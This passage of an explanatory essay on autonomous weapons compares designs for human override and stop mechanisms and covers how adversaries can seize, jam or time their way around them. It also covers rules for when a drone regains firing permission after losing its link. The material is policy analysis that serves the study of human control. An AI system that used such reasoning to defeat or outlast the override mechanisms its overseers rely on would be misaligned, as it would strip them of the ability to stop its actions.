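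NATO's 2021 AI strategy has a similar principle about deactivating systems that misbehave. International agreement beyond NATO is weaker. In early September 2026, after three years of talks among 128 states, a United Nations forum in Geneva agreed on a text on autonomous weapons. Arab News reports that it calls for a ban on weapons whose effects are unpredictable or that are designed to target people directly, and for mandatory human supervision of the rest. The text is not binding, and the United States and Russia oppose negotiations on a binding treaty. Seventy-six states support one, and they hoped a review conference in November would open formal talks.

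A binding duty to supervise would affect security as well as ethics. A person can supervise a distant weapon only over a communications link, which an enemy can jam or study. The duty would be especially hard to meet for submarines and other underwater vehicles, because radio hardly works under water. States that accepted the duty would have to decide whether a weapon that loses contact must stop. A treaty that required it to stop would in effect make public part of the weapon's lost-link rule, which sets how it behaves when it loses contact.

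### An off button that the enemy also wants

In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the main objection to remote overrides, which is that an adversary will try very hard to press any off button. He would rather have a person examine the weapon and its surroundings before the mission and decide whether to send it, even though nobody may be able to recall it afterwards.

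Danks's proposal removes the enemy's opportunity to seize or jam the override after launch. It works well for a missile that arrives in three minutes but less well for a drone that circles for hours, although he thought that such weapons also need a yes-or-no decision before launch. If the chance that civilians enter the target area is 2 per cent a minute, the chance that they have done so is about 10 per cent after five minutes but 91 per cent after two hours, by which time the conditions under which the attack was approved have probably changed.

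An enemy can also deliberately make the approval out of date. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt them individually, because nobody approved those attacks. If the drones must stop, tanks can easily defend themselves by scattering, but if the drones may continue, they could attack tanks that were never in the formation.

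Danks also pointed out that an adversary can trick a weapon without breaking into it, for instance by changing what its sensors detect. Removing the off button does not prevent this, and it leaves the owner unable to intervene if the trick works.

Authority that expires is a compromise between an override and a single approval. The weapon may attack for, say, ten minutes and must then stop unless it receives a renewal, much like the exported weapons in Zittrain's proposal. On the same 2 per cent assumption, the chance that civilians arrive before the authority expires is about 18 per cent. The owner could also keep an override in peacetime and switch it off in war, as Frankel suggested for nuclear missiles. The table compares these designs, assuming that the override can only stop the weapon and that the cryptography is sound.

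| Design | Seizing | Blocking | Observing | Planning around | Delay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | No override to seize | Nothing to block | No override traffic | Enemy offers decoys, knowing that nobody can call off the attack | None | Works without a link, but mistakes run their course |
| Permanent remote override | Possible throughout the mission with a stolen key | Jamming stops the veto, or stops the attack if silence means refusal | Traffic may reveal the weapon | Enemy moves during the veto window | Up to the full window for each attack | Can correct mistakes while the link works |
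| Approval before launch only | Possible only before launch | Possible only before launch | No override traffic after launch | Enemy moves or scatters after launch | Before launch only | Works without a link, but the approval goes out of date |
| Authority that expires | Forged renewals prolong an attack | Jamming renewals ends it early | Renewals may reveal the weapon | Enemy hides until the time runs out | None until renewal is due | Limits how long a mistake lasts, but may stop a sound weapon |
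| Override switched off in war | Possible until the switch-off | Enemy may block the switch-off order | Traffic until the switch-off | Enemy strikes first, while the override still works | None after the switch-off | Cannot correct mistakes in war |

A weapon without an override rates best against enemy seizure, blocking and observation, but the Patriot incidents show why an army should not choose it for that reason alone. The Patriot software made its worst mistakes in ordinary operation, when no enemy had access to the system. An army that considered only hostile access would remove the override, and with it the means of dealing with such mistakes.

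Switching the override off in war suits nuclear missiles much better than armed drones. Nuclear forces are at peace almost all the time, when the main fear is an accidental launch. Armed drones carry out most of their attacks in war, so the override would be off during nearly all the mistakes it could have stopped.

Approval before launch with a fixed expiry time is probably the best of these choices for a drone that flies beyond reliable radio range. If the drone accepts no renewals, it needs no link after launch, and the expiry limits the damage in Scharre's sense. A rival who learns the expiry time can wait it out, so the owner should vary it between missions. A local switch avoids most of the difficulty for a weapon with a crew beside it. Neither arrangement helps much with a long mission among civilians, where a commander may have to accept the risks of a remote override or not send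 the weapon.

### When a weapon may regain permission

A weapon that stops when its link or sensors fail also needs a rule for starting again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examines this rule in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is a loitering drone that loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up permission to attack. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the drone may regain full permission as soon as it receives one clean position signal or the link returns for a moment.

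Even without a key, an enemy could exploit this by jamming in pulses, because he would control the conditions that determine whether the drone can fire. Oktenli therefore wants weapons to lose firing permission immediately but regain it slowly, after good evidence has lasted for some time, a second sensor has confirmed it, or an operator has approved.

A rough calculation shows the benefit. Suppose that the drone checks its navigation once a second and that, under jamming, a bad reading looks clean 10 per cent of the time. If one clean reading restores permission, the chance that this happens within a minute is:

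1 − 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 99.8 per cent

If the drone needs five clean readings in a row and the readings are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. But an enemy who feeds the drone a steady false signal could produce five clean readings as easily as one, so adding a second kind of sensor may help more than requiring more readings.

The slow rule also makes attacks easier to block. If the drone needs five clean seconds, an enemy can keep it from attacking by jamming for one second in every five. With a 30-second rule, the enemy needs to jam only about 3 per cent of the time, which saves power and makes the transmitter harder to find. Oktenli recognises that intermittent jamming can take little power and be hard to locate. He also considers the objection that an enemy will jam continuously to create a safe area, and replies that giving a weapon full permission does not defeat the jamming; it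 only lets the weapon fire on bad evidence.

His remedy is to take away only the permissions that the failure affects. A drone that loses its general permission to attack could still navigate, follow a target or pass on data, and it might still be allowed to attack certain targets that several of its own sensors can confirm. Jamming then gains the enemy less. But each exception needs its own rule, and an enemy who learns the rules can choose which sensor to disrupt.

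Oktenli also wants each permission to be valid only for the evidence that justified it. If the target track, navigation fix or software version changes before the drone fires, the drone would need new permission. This would prevent it from using an old approval on a new target, though frequent changes could keep delaying it in a fast battle. He does not propose one waiting time for all weapons, because a short-range defence under heavy attack cannot wait as long as a drone flying near civilians. Testers could find a suitable time by jamming a weapon in pulses and recording, second by second, which actions its software would have permitted.
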